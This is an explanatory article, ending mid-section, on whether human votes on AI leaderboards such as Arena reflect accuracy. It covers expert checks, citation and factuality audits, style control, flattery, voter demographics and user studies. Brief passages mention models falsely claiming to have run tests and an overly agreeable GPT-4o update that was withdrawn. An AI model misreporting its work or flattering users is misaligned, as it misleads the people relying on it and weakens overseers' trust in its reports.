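A correlation across models doesn't show whether voters picked the correct answer in any particular battle. To find that out, someone has to check both answers. The graduate students who fact-checked 160 Arena battles for Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in 2024 spent an average of three to five minutes on each.

### What the early expert checks found

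Arena's users agreed with those student experts 72% to 83% of the time, but always voting for GPT-4-Turbo would have produced more agreement. Every battle compared GPT-4-Turbo with a much weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo 83% to 89% of the time.

A fairer comparison is with the agreement that chance would produce. Against Llama-2-13B, users chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75% of battles. The same calculation for each pair of judges gives these results, which are approximate because of ties:

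| Judges | GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 73% | 75% |
| Users and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 78% | 73% |
| Users and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% | 67% |
| Users and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 90% | 79% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 76% |

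Users agreed with the experts more often than chance would predict in three of the four comparisons, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The experts' agreement with each other was not always much further above chance. So the check gives the votes some support, but far less than the agreement rates of 72% to 83% suggest.

*VisionArena* (2024), which describes an arena for questions about images, largely avoids this problem because its experts judged five battles from every pair of models. On 100 battles that three experts labeled, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when neither called a tie, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (77%). The experts' labels also produced nearly the same ranking of models as the users' votes, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the experts, who were PhD students, recorded which answer they preferred, so they may have shared the voters' tastes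 as well as their judgement.

### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 on battles between models that search the web and cite what they find. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, so the researchers checked the citations, as voters could have done themselves. For about 800 conversations, an AI system split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

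The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry fit. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalized scale, one extra unit of either would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to about 57%. Voters apparently credited irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

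Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more ground, and a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were for claims that differed only slightly from the source, which a careful reader might forgive. The AI system may also have mislabeled some citations, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they should. Still, the simplest explanation is that many voters noticed the citations but didn't open them.

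Researchers voting on questions about scientific papers seem to be more careful. On *SciArena*, they favored answers with supporting citations and marked down those with irrelevant or contradicting ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while an equal increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists.

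Expertise may not fully explain the difference. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers and removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points, so its voters have fewer distractions. They also had access to the sources, but Search Arena's voters had links to their sources too, so access alone doesn't make people check them.

### How Arena's factuality audit works

A citation check tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. On July 14, 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that adds checks of factual accuracy to its votes. AI agents do the checking, so it can cover far more battles than graduate students could.

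Arena first draws battles at random and breaks each answer into single claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, a statement of the US president's age qualifies, but an opinion of the president's performance or a detail from an invented story doesn't.

Search agents then look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. For instance, if claims the agents rate at 90% are true only 80% of the time, calibration lowers the 90% to 80%.

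The next step turns the probabilities into a result for the battle. Arena averages them for each answer, giving m_A and m_B, and awards answer A this share of a win:

1 / (1 + exp(-(m_A - m_B) / T))

Suppose answer A makes five claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.14, and answer B makes two, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95. The averages are 0.80 for A and 0.96 for B. If T were 0.1, A would get 0.17 of a win and B 0.83. Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so T must be small enough that an ordinary gap in truthfulness counts as a fairly decisive win.

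Some answers contain no checkable claims, and Arena has separate rules for them:

| Claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make claims | Formula above |
| Only one does, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one does, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the answer with the false claims |
| Neither does | No result, but the human vote still counts |

A model that refuses to answer can therefore never lose the factual part of a battle. Arena relies on voters to punish such refusals.

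Finally, Arena fits one rating per model to both kinds of result. It chooses the ratings that minimize

(1 - w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

plus a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. L_votes and L_facts measure how badly the ratings fit the votes and the factuality results (each is a negative log-likelihood), and w is the factuality weight, 25% by default.

With only two models, the fit gives each a predicted win rate of 0.75 times its share of the votes plus 0.25 times its share of the factuality results. A model that wins 55% of the votes would be level with its rival if it got 35% of the factuality results. In the earlier example, where voters noticed a quarter of lone errors and the less accurate Y led, X would need about 60% of the factuality results to catch up. To draw level, a model needs a factual lead roughly three times as large as its deficit in votes. The model in fifteenth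 place on the November 2026 text board, 34 points behind the leader, would need a factual lead of a little over 100 points.

### Which models rose and fell

The audit covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged 5 claims each and search answers nearly 10. The audit rated 87% of the claims in text battles as true and 89% of those in search battles, where models had web access. The questions differed, though, because Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need the web to the search board. Models did well on mathematics and worst on legal and government questions.

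Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also lost points, though some from Mistral and Tencent did not.

Over time, nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, which newer Gemini models had replaced. Grok's factuality dropped sharply from version 4 to 4.1 and then recovered, but Grok 4.3, one of the more factual later versions, was far less popular with voters.

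### What "largely orthogonal" does and doesn't mean

Across models, Arena found a "weak positive correlation" between preference and factuality scores. It calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. The Gemini trend fits this reading. If voters reliably rewarded true claims, a developer's models would be unlikely to gain votes while becoming less accurate. The Gemini models must have improved in some other way that voters valued, perhaps by giving fuller answers or using a friendlier tone.

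But the scoring itself can weaken the correlation, so a weak correlation doesn't show that voters ignore the truth. Averaging the truth of an answer's claims favors answers that make few claims. Suppose two models each have an 87% chance of getting any claim right, and the checker never makes a mistake. If one model makes a single claim per answer and the other makes ten, the single-claim answer will have the higher average 65% of the time, the same average 22% of the time, and the lower average 13% of the time. Arena gives less credit for a narrow win, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

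In Miroyan and colleagues' data, by contrast, longer answers won more votes, especially on questions that needed more than a quick fact. A model that writes long, detailed answers could therefore gain votes and lose factuality points even if its claims were as reliable as other models'. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and acknowledges that most people would prefer an informative answer that is 90% true to a sparse one that is 100% true, unless the stakes were extremely high.

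Another reason to expect a weak correlation is that most claims are true, which leaves models less room to differ. Suppose every answer makes five claims, and 90% of one model's claims are true compared with 84% of another's. If errors are independent, the first model gives an entirely correct answer 59% of the time and the second 42%. If voters always chose the entirely correct answer when there was exactly one, and tossed a coin otherwise, the first model would lead by about 60 rating points. If they noticed the difference in only a quarter of the battles with exactly one entirely correct answer, its lead would be about 15 points, which a small advantage in style could easily hide.

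Factual accuracy is also only part of what makes an answer useful. About a quarter of text battles had no factual claims that Arena could check. A working program or a good plan for a difficult conversation may contain hardly any, so a model could deserve its votes on these tasks and still have an average factuality score. The audit also can't detect when a model falsely tells the user it ran tests, because nobody can verify that on the web.

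The checker is an AI system, and AI systems disagree about facts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which five AI systems judged 1,000 claims that users had wanted checked. At least one system disagreed with the others on 67% of the claims. This figure overstates the problem for Arena, because people tend to ask for checks on disputed claims and the systems had to choose among four labels, including "mostly true" and "misleading", which are easy to confuse. Arena's agents all search for evidence, and they estimate a probability instead of choosing a label.

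Even a good checker will be wrong about many of the claims it rejects, though, because false claims are fairly rare. If 13% of claims are false and the checker is right 95% of the time, about a quarter of the claims it marks as false will be true. Calibration can correct the average, but it doesn't identify the wrongly rejected claims. These mistakes would bias the ratings if the checker made the same factual errors as one developer's models. Arena has found a related problem in AI judges, which prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, but those judges were comparing whole answers, not checking facts against web pages.

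A more direct test would use only battles in which one answer contained a false claim and the other, of similar length, didn't. The share of votes that went to the error-free answer would show how much voters notice or care about errors. Arena's audit already has both pieces of information for each battle. A correlation between the models' overall scores can't isolate the voters' response to errors, because it also reflects everything else that makes a model popular.

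### When voters watch the task being done

Voters may do better when they can see the result. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared AI agents that operate a computer. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, perhaps by uploading a file or opening a website, and writes a task. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical machines. The user watches both recordings side by side, votes for the better agent, and marks each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong.

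The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants. The table shows the 12 agents' ratings and how often users marked their work correct.

| Agent | Rating | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1,023 | 38.5% |
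| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1,002 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.96. Of the 66 pairs of agents, only four appear in opposite orders, and two more have equal ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness was the main influence on votes. When users marked both attempts correct, neither the number of steps nor the time taken had a consistent effect on which agent won.

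The main weakness is that the same person cast the vote and marked the work. A voter who liked an agent may have marked it more generously, and one who missed an error would have missed it in both judgements. To test the marks, the researchers gave 100 recordings to three other annotators. Their agreement on correctness was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The marks are therefore unlikely to be mostly personal taste, though they could still miss errors that nobody could see in the recording.

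The agents also differed far more than the leading chat models do, with success rates from under 9% to over 52%. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore little evidence that votes could separate close competitors.

Correctness also can't account for all the votes. If users voted only on correctness, tossing a coin whenever both agents succeeded or both failed, and the agents succeeded independently of each other, Claude Sonnet 4 would lead Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 148 points, less than half the actual gap. One reason is that users still had preferences when both agents failed. In a study of 100 cases, Wang and colleagues found that an agent could win without finishing if it had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to fix its mistakes. Users also preferred agents that asked one or two questions to those that asked none or many. Much of this is reasonable, since a half-finished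 job may save someone time, but users could also be voting for visible effort when the result doesn't justify it.

### Why the ranking differed from fixed benchmarks

Computer Agent Arena's ranking didn't match the agents' results on established tests. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 both ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two web-browsing benchmarks, but users put Claude ahead of both. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had a reported score of 60.1%, a record, on a version of OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. Users ranked it fifth and marked 41.8% of its work correct.

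These reversals don't necessarily show that votes fail to track success, because users also marked CoAct-1 as succeeding less often. Its success rate therefore differed between the benchmark and the arena, probably because the tasks were different. An AI classifier labeled only 21% of 1,000 user tasks as similar to OSWorld's. The users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details that the agent had to guess or ask about. An agent can be very good at precisely worded tasks and much worse at vague ones, so a fixed benchmark may be the poorer test of success for someone whose requests are vague.

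### What watching adds, and what it misses

One user asked for a PDF to be encrypted with a password, then reopened to check that the encryption had worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won the vote with work that the user marked correct, while UI-TARS-1.5 got only partway. In an ordinary chat battle, both models might have given confident instructions for encrypting a PDF, and the user would have had to vote before trying either. Voters who watch the task can see whether the file is locked, so they are more likely to notice an error.

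A small experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They cut 100 pairs of recordings to the first 15 steps and had three annotators vote again. The new ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.71 with the originals, so people who saw less of the work ranked the agents somewhat differently. Some of the change is probably noise, though, because there were few battles and the voters were different. In programming, users can also run the code before they vote, and *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that doing so gives more reliable preferences.

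None of this is a controlled comparison with Arena's factuality audit, which used different models, tasks and definitions of success. A better experiment would give two groups of voters the same pairs of attempts, showing one group only the agents' written reports and the other both the reports and the finished work. Checking the work independently would then show which group's votes were more accurate.

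Recordings can also leave out errors. CoAct-1 often chose the wrong tool for everyday tasks, and because its code ran in the background, users could see the resulting errors only if they affected the desktop. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula may look finished in the recording, and its owner may not find the mistake until weeks after the vote.

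## What else moves votes: length, formatting, flattery and who is voting

Voters who can't spot an error still have to choose between two answers, and they can see length, layout and tone at a glance. Arena has measured how strongly these features correlate with winning, and it removes part of their effect from its ratings. It is harder to adjust for differences among voters, who vary in age, language and purpose and have become more demanding over time.

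### How style control works

In August 2024, a research organization called LMSYS was running Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the fit uses the difference between the two answers divided by their total:

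(feature_A - feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

An answer that is 20 tokens longer than the other scores 0.02 if the shorter one has 500 tokens, but 0.33 if it has 20. LMSYS then normalizes these scores and estimates one coefficient per feature, along with the models' strengths.

The difference in length between two models' answers varies from battle to battle, which helps separate the effect of length from the models' strength. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the extra wins count toward the effect of length instead of A's rating. The remaining rating gap estimates how A would do against B if their answers always matched in length and formatting.

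In a fit with all four features, length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. One extra unit of length on the normalized scale would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 56%, as much as a 43-point rating lead would. One extra unit each of lists, headers and bold text would together be equal to a lead of about 13 points.

The formatting coefficients were larger when LMSYS left length out of the fit. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's coefficient can include some of the effect of a related feature that was left out.

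The correction changed the ranks of 15 of the 20 models that LMSYS listed. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Rank before | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

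Five of the listed models had been tied for sixth place and ended up between fourth and eighteenth. A version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed in first place, but on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie with it.

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but not on every leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena made plain Bradley-Terry ratings the default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

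Style doesn't decide most votes. Liu (2026) analyzed 140,000 Arena battles and tried to predict the winners from style features alone. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656. Given one battle that a model won and one that it lost, they would score the win higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When removing length removes quality

LMSYS acknowledged that style control is observational and that length may correlate with quality. Its example is a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is both longer and better. The fitted model doesn't include a measure of each answer's quality, so its estimate of the effect of length includes some of the effect of quality.

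Suppose that, across the whole site, answers one unit longer win 56% of otherwise even battles. Model X's answers are always one unit longer than model Y's, and X wins 56% of the time. Plain ratings put X about 40 points ahead, while style control rates the two models equally. That correction is right if X's extra length is padding, but it removes a real advantage if the extra sentences warn about a drug interaction that Y never mentions. Style control can't distinguish these cases, because the votes and word counts would be the same in both.

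The correction can also remove too little. It adjusts only for the features in the fit, and it applies the same coefficient for each feature to every prompt, although an extra 300 words may help someone learning statistics and annoy someone who asked for a phone number. This may be why longer answers were still associated with higher ratings in RSI Arena after style control.

LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. A trial could rewrite one answer at two lengths, keeping the same claims, and show each version to randomly chosen voters. Any difference in the votes would then come from wording and length rather than content.

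There is also a good argument for leaving style in the ratings. As LMSYS put it, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." Someone resetting a router may succeed with a numbered list and get lost in a dense paragraph that contains the same steps. But layout doesn't help a developer whose software extracts one number from each answer. LMSYS therefore published both rankings, and a buyer can choose according to who or what will read the answers.

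Neither ranking measures whether the answers were correct. At best, style control reduces the distraction of style, which helps only if voters can recognize the better content without it.

### Friendly tone and flattery

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

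Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Those percentages don't control for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. The full fit does, and in it a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a neutral tone -0.0258, compared with 0.2381 for length. Emoji had almost no effect (-0.0039). So voters seem to like warmth, but length mattered far more. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lost places after the correction, and Claude 3.7 gained some.

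Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers think this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them, so a harsh answer is what they asked for. Removing the effect of tone from such battles would also remove some of the credit a model earns for doing the task.

The tone classifier couldn't distinguish cheerfulness from flattery because it was instructed to ignore the user's messages. A model can warmly tell a user that their business plan will fail, or agree with a false belief in a neutral tone. The classifier's results are therefore weak evidence about whether voters reward a model for agreeing with them.

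There is some evidence that voters reward flattery. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites earlier research on human and AI judges, which found that people were less sensitive to errors and favored answers that shared their stance, whereas advanced AI judges put more emphasis on correctness. It also cites a study in which an assertive manner biased human feedback and factual errors counted for too little. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update, which shows that flattery can get past a company's checks.

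In *PersistBench*, by contrast, judges rated the less sycophantic models higher. But the more capable models may have been both less sycophantic and better at writing. The judges were also comparing answers based on memories of a user, and flattery may sway judges less when it is aimed at someone else. In an ordinary Arena battle, the voter writes the prompt, and the model may praise the voter's own opinion or work.

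Flattery is worse for a rating than padding if it changes what the user believes. A user can skim an answer that is too long, but a user whom a chatbot tells that a flawed argument is sound has less reason to check it. The flattery then causes both the mistaken belief and the vote.

### Differences by age and by question

Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on 23,404 recruited participants in the US and UK rather than website visitors. They recruited from 22 groups, each defined by country plus age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to match census data. The researchers work at Prolific, the company that recruited and paid the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

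Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The median conversation lasted six turns. Participants then compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner or called a tie. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and estimates an adjustment for each demographic group.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The order of the other models depended on the voter's age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older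 one.

Sampling error must account for some of the changes in rank, especially among models that are close together. It probably doesn't explain why the differences by age were about twice as large as those by politics or ethnicity, because it affects all three comparisons. Participants chose their own topics, which is a better reason for caution. If older people asked different kinds of questions, some of the age difference came from the tasks rather than from taste. Either way, a leaderboard with mostly young voters would have ranked Magistral Medium higher than older users would.

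The ranking also depended on what users were asked to rate. xAI's Grok-3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning, but eighth for communication style and how smoothly it interacted. A single overall vote would not show this difference. The task performance scores are still users' impressions, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the work was correct.

Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy in these conversations, or six turns may not show whether a model is reliable. In the second case, most participants chose an overall winner without much information about reliability.

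### How well one ranking predicts everyone's votes

Averaging over such different people should make a single ranking a weaker guide to any one vote. Moondra and colleagues measured this on about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. Their global Bradley-Terry ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only 10.3% of all votes, even though it was fitted to those same votes.

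The figure makes the ranking look worse than it is. A 70% chance requires a lead of 147 Elo points, so battles between closer models could not count, however accurate the ratings were. If favorites with leads of at least that size won about three-quarters of their battles, only about 14% of battles paired models that far apart. Moondra and colleagues point out that Arena's published algorithm favors matches between similarly ranked models, which makes confident forecasts rarer. Arena now describes its sampling of public models as "typically uniform", but many random pairings are also close when dozens of models have similar ratings.

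Moondra and colleagues also report that roughly two-thirds or more of decisive votes (72% in the introduction) are canceled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. That much cancellation can occur without groups of voters who have conflicting tastes. If one model beats another in 64 of 100 battles, the 36 losses cancel 36 of the wins, so 72% of the votes cancel. A Bradley-Terry model predicts this 64% win rate for two models rated 100 points apart, so the same share of votes would cancel even if the ratings were exactly right.

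Comparing languages gives stronger evidence of disagreement. When the researchers ranked models within language families, five of the leading models in the global ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4, one of the global top five, came last of 52 among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Across 388 rankings, those for single languages and language families gave the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking did. Rankings for types of task were hardly better than the global one.

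Small groups can make this comparison look better than it is. The researchers kept any group with at least 50 votes, and a ranking of 52 models has enough adjustable strengths to fit 50 votes almost perfectly, including any flukes. A model that won all of its few battles in one language would get an enormous rating. The researchers also fitted rankings to random groups of votes and found much smaller gaps between models, which suggests that the language differences are real if the random groups were just as small. Forecasting new votes in each language would show how large those differences are.

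Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. Five of them covered 96% of votes, meaning at least one of the five predicted the vote to within a fixed margin of error. The global ranking covered 21% at the same margin. But using several rankings gives several chances to match each vote. A ranking with near-certain predictions and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote, without helping anyone choose a model. A set is useful only if people can tell beforehand which ranking applies to them. Dividing the rankings by language makes that easier, because users know which language they're writing in.

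### Rankings that change with the prompt

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's strength vary with a measurable property of the prompt. In the simplest version, the strength of model i is

s_i(x) = a_i + b_i × x

where x could be the prompt's length. The fit estimates a starting strength and a slope for every model. If A led B by 60 points on the shortest prompts and lost 15 points of that lead with every additional 100 tokens, the two would be level at 400 tokens, and B would be the better choice beyond that.

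The researchers fitted this model to five older chatbots, including GPT-4 and the small open model Vicuna-7b, using a set of about 55,000 Arena comparisons. The estimated order changed as prompts got longer. They also computed ranges for the chatbots' ranks that should all be correct at once 95% of the time. These ranges were narrow for short prompts but widened as prompts grew, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported a definite order among several chatbots.

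A more specific ranking is therefore not always more useful, because it is based on fewer votes. Arena's Expert leaderboard, for example, uses only the hardest 5.5% of prompts. If all votes were equally informative, its confidence intervals would be about four times as wide as those for all prompts. Arena says expert prompts separate models more sharply, which makes up for some of the lost precision. A buyer with unusual needs may still have to choose between a precise ranking based on other people's prompts and a less precise one based on prompts like their own.

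The prompts people submit to Arena are also an odd mixture. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena judgements from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% concerned programming or AI, probably because many developers use the site. Users asked 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry".

People will choose a winner even when they have almost nothing to judge. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", yet users picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% of battles overall. Jung and colleagues consider many of these choices arbitrary because the answers were often nearly the same. Some voters may have preferred a warmer reply, but neither model had a task to succeed at. Greetings made up less than 1% of the data, so they can't have changed the ratings much.

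### Rising standards

The people who vote also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between models that hadn't changed, either dated versions from AI companies or open models with fixed weights, so product updates couldn't explain a change in the votes. Brand reputation couldn't explain it either, because voters didn't know which models they were judging.

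The share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of unchanged models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes from both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

The rise came partly from the same voters choosing "both are bad" more often. The researchers tracked voters through identifiers based on network addresses, which several people can share. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, but the data contained no prompt text, so subtler changes in what people asked could still have contributed.

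In 2024, voters rejected more answers, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Chen and colleagues note that a voter can become harsher by demanding more or by noticing more flaws. If voters had become much better at noticing errors, the stronger model's share might have risen. The flat share is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a rise in "both are bad" votes also changes which battles end with a winner.

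For ratings, these results are fairly reassuring. A Bradley-Terry fit depends on which answer wins, so a general rise in standards need not change it. Whether it does depends on how the analyst counts pairs in which voters reject both answers. Suppose one model consistently wins 60% of decisive votes against another and there are no ordinary ties. If the analyst leaves out the "both are bad" votes, its lead is 70 points. If each one counts as half a win for both models, the lead is 59 points when voters reject both answers 15.5% of the time and 54 points when they do so 23.3% of the time.

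Absolute verdicts are much less comparable over time. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would win 78% of its contests with an average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Anyone measuring success by that share would conclude that AI had made no progress in 15 months. To correct for this, the researchers suggest having voters keep judging some unchanged models and subtracting the trend in those models' results. When they estimated the monthly trend from other models' battles and subtracted it, a model's average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

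### Three reasons a vote can go to the wrong answer

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a rental contract. One model gives a complete summary, and the other gives a shorter one that leaves out a penalty for moving out early. The user votes for the shorter one. An expert who marks summaries for completeness would call that vote wrong, but it could have happened in three different ways.

The user may have missed the error because they hadn't read the contract. Users often miss factual errors this way. Arena acknowledges that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect accuracy. Chiang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for most disagreements between users and experts.

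Or the user may have noticed the omission and still valued something else more, such as a summary they could read in a minute. People want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was below 25%. The other 51% may also have wanted truthfulness, since the answers averaged only 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first. Even the people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

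The third possibility is that the user had a different task in mind from the one the expert graded. The user may only have wanted to know when the lease ends, which the shorter summary gave in its first line. Vague prompts make this mismatch more likely, as do requests like "roast me", where the obvious standard for a good answer doesn't apply.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking voters to write down what they need before seeing the answers, then pointing out the error after the vote and letting them change it. Voters who switched had probably missed the error. Those who kept their vote either valued something else or had a different task, and what they wrote beforehand would help show which.

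The remedy depends on why voters preferred the shorter summary. If most had missed the penalty clause, a leaderboard could combine their votes with an expert's check. If they knew about the clause and preferred brevity, a separate ranking for people who want short answers would serve them better. If they only wanted the end date, the expert's marks would make the ratings less accurate, because the shorter summary was the one that succeeded.

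## Experiments that measured both what users preferred and what they achieved

Several experiments since 2024 have let people work with an AI's answers and measured both what they liked and how well they did. In most of these experiments, the two were only loosely related.

### Programmers with different assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the code passed hidden tests. To measure preference, they recorded how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and asked them at the end to rate how helpful the assistant was.

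The table's time and helpfulness columns combine the typing and chat versions of each model. Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

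Models with better benchmark scores generally made programmers faster, but not in proportion. In chat, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and its users finished tasks about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

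The preference measures matched the helpfulness ratings but not the time savings, because they ranked CodeLlama-7b above CodeLlama-34b. The larger model's chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5, and many programmers complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't necessarily match performance.

That conclusion depends on very few models. Both rankings put GPT-3.5 first, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Two random rankings of three models would agree on at least two of the three pairs half the time. Each programmer also used only one model, so nobody chose between two answers as an Arena voter does.

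Accepting a suggestion is also a hasty judgment, since programmers often accept code to look at it and then delete it. When the researchers checked accepted code up to a minute later, programmers had kept suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. How often programmers kept code therefore matched the time savings better than how often they first accepted it.

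### Voting on a plan, then using one

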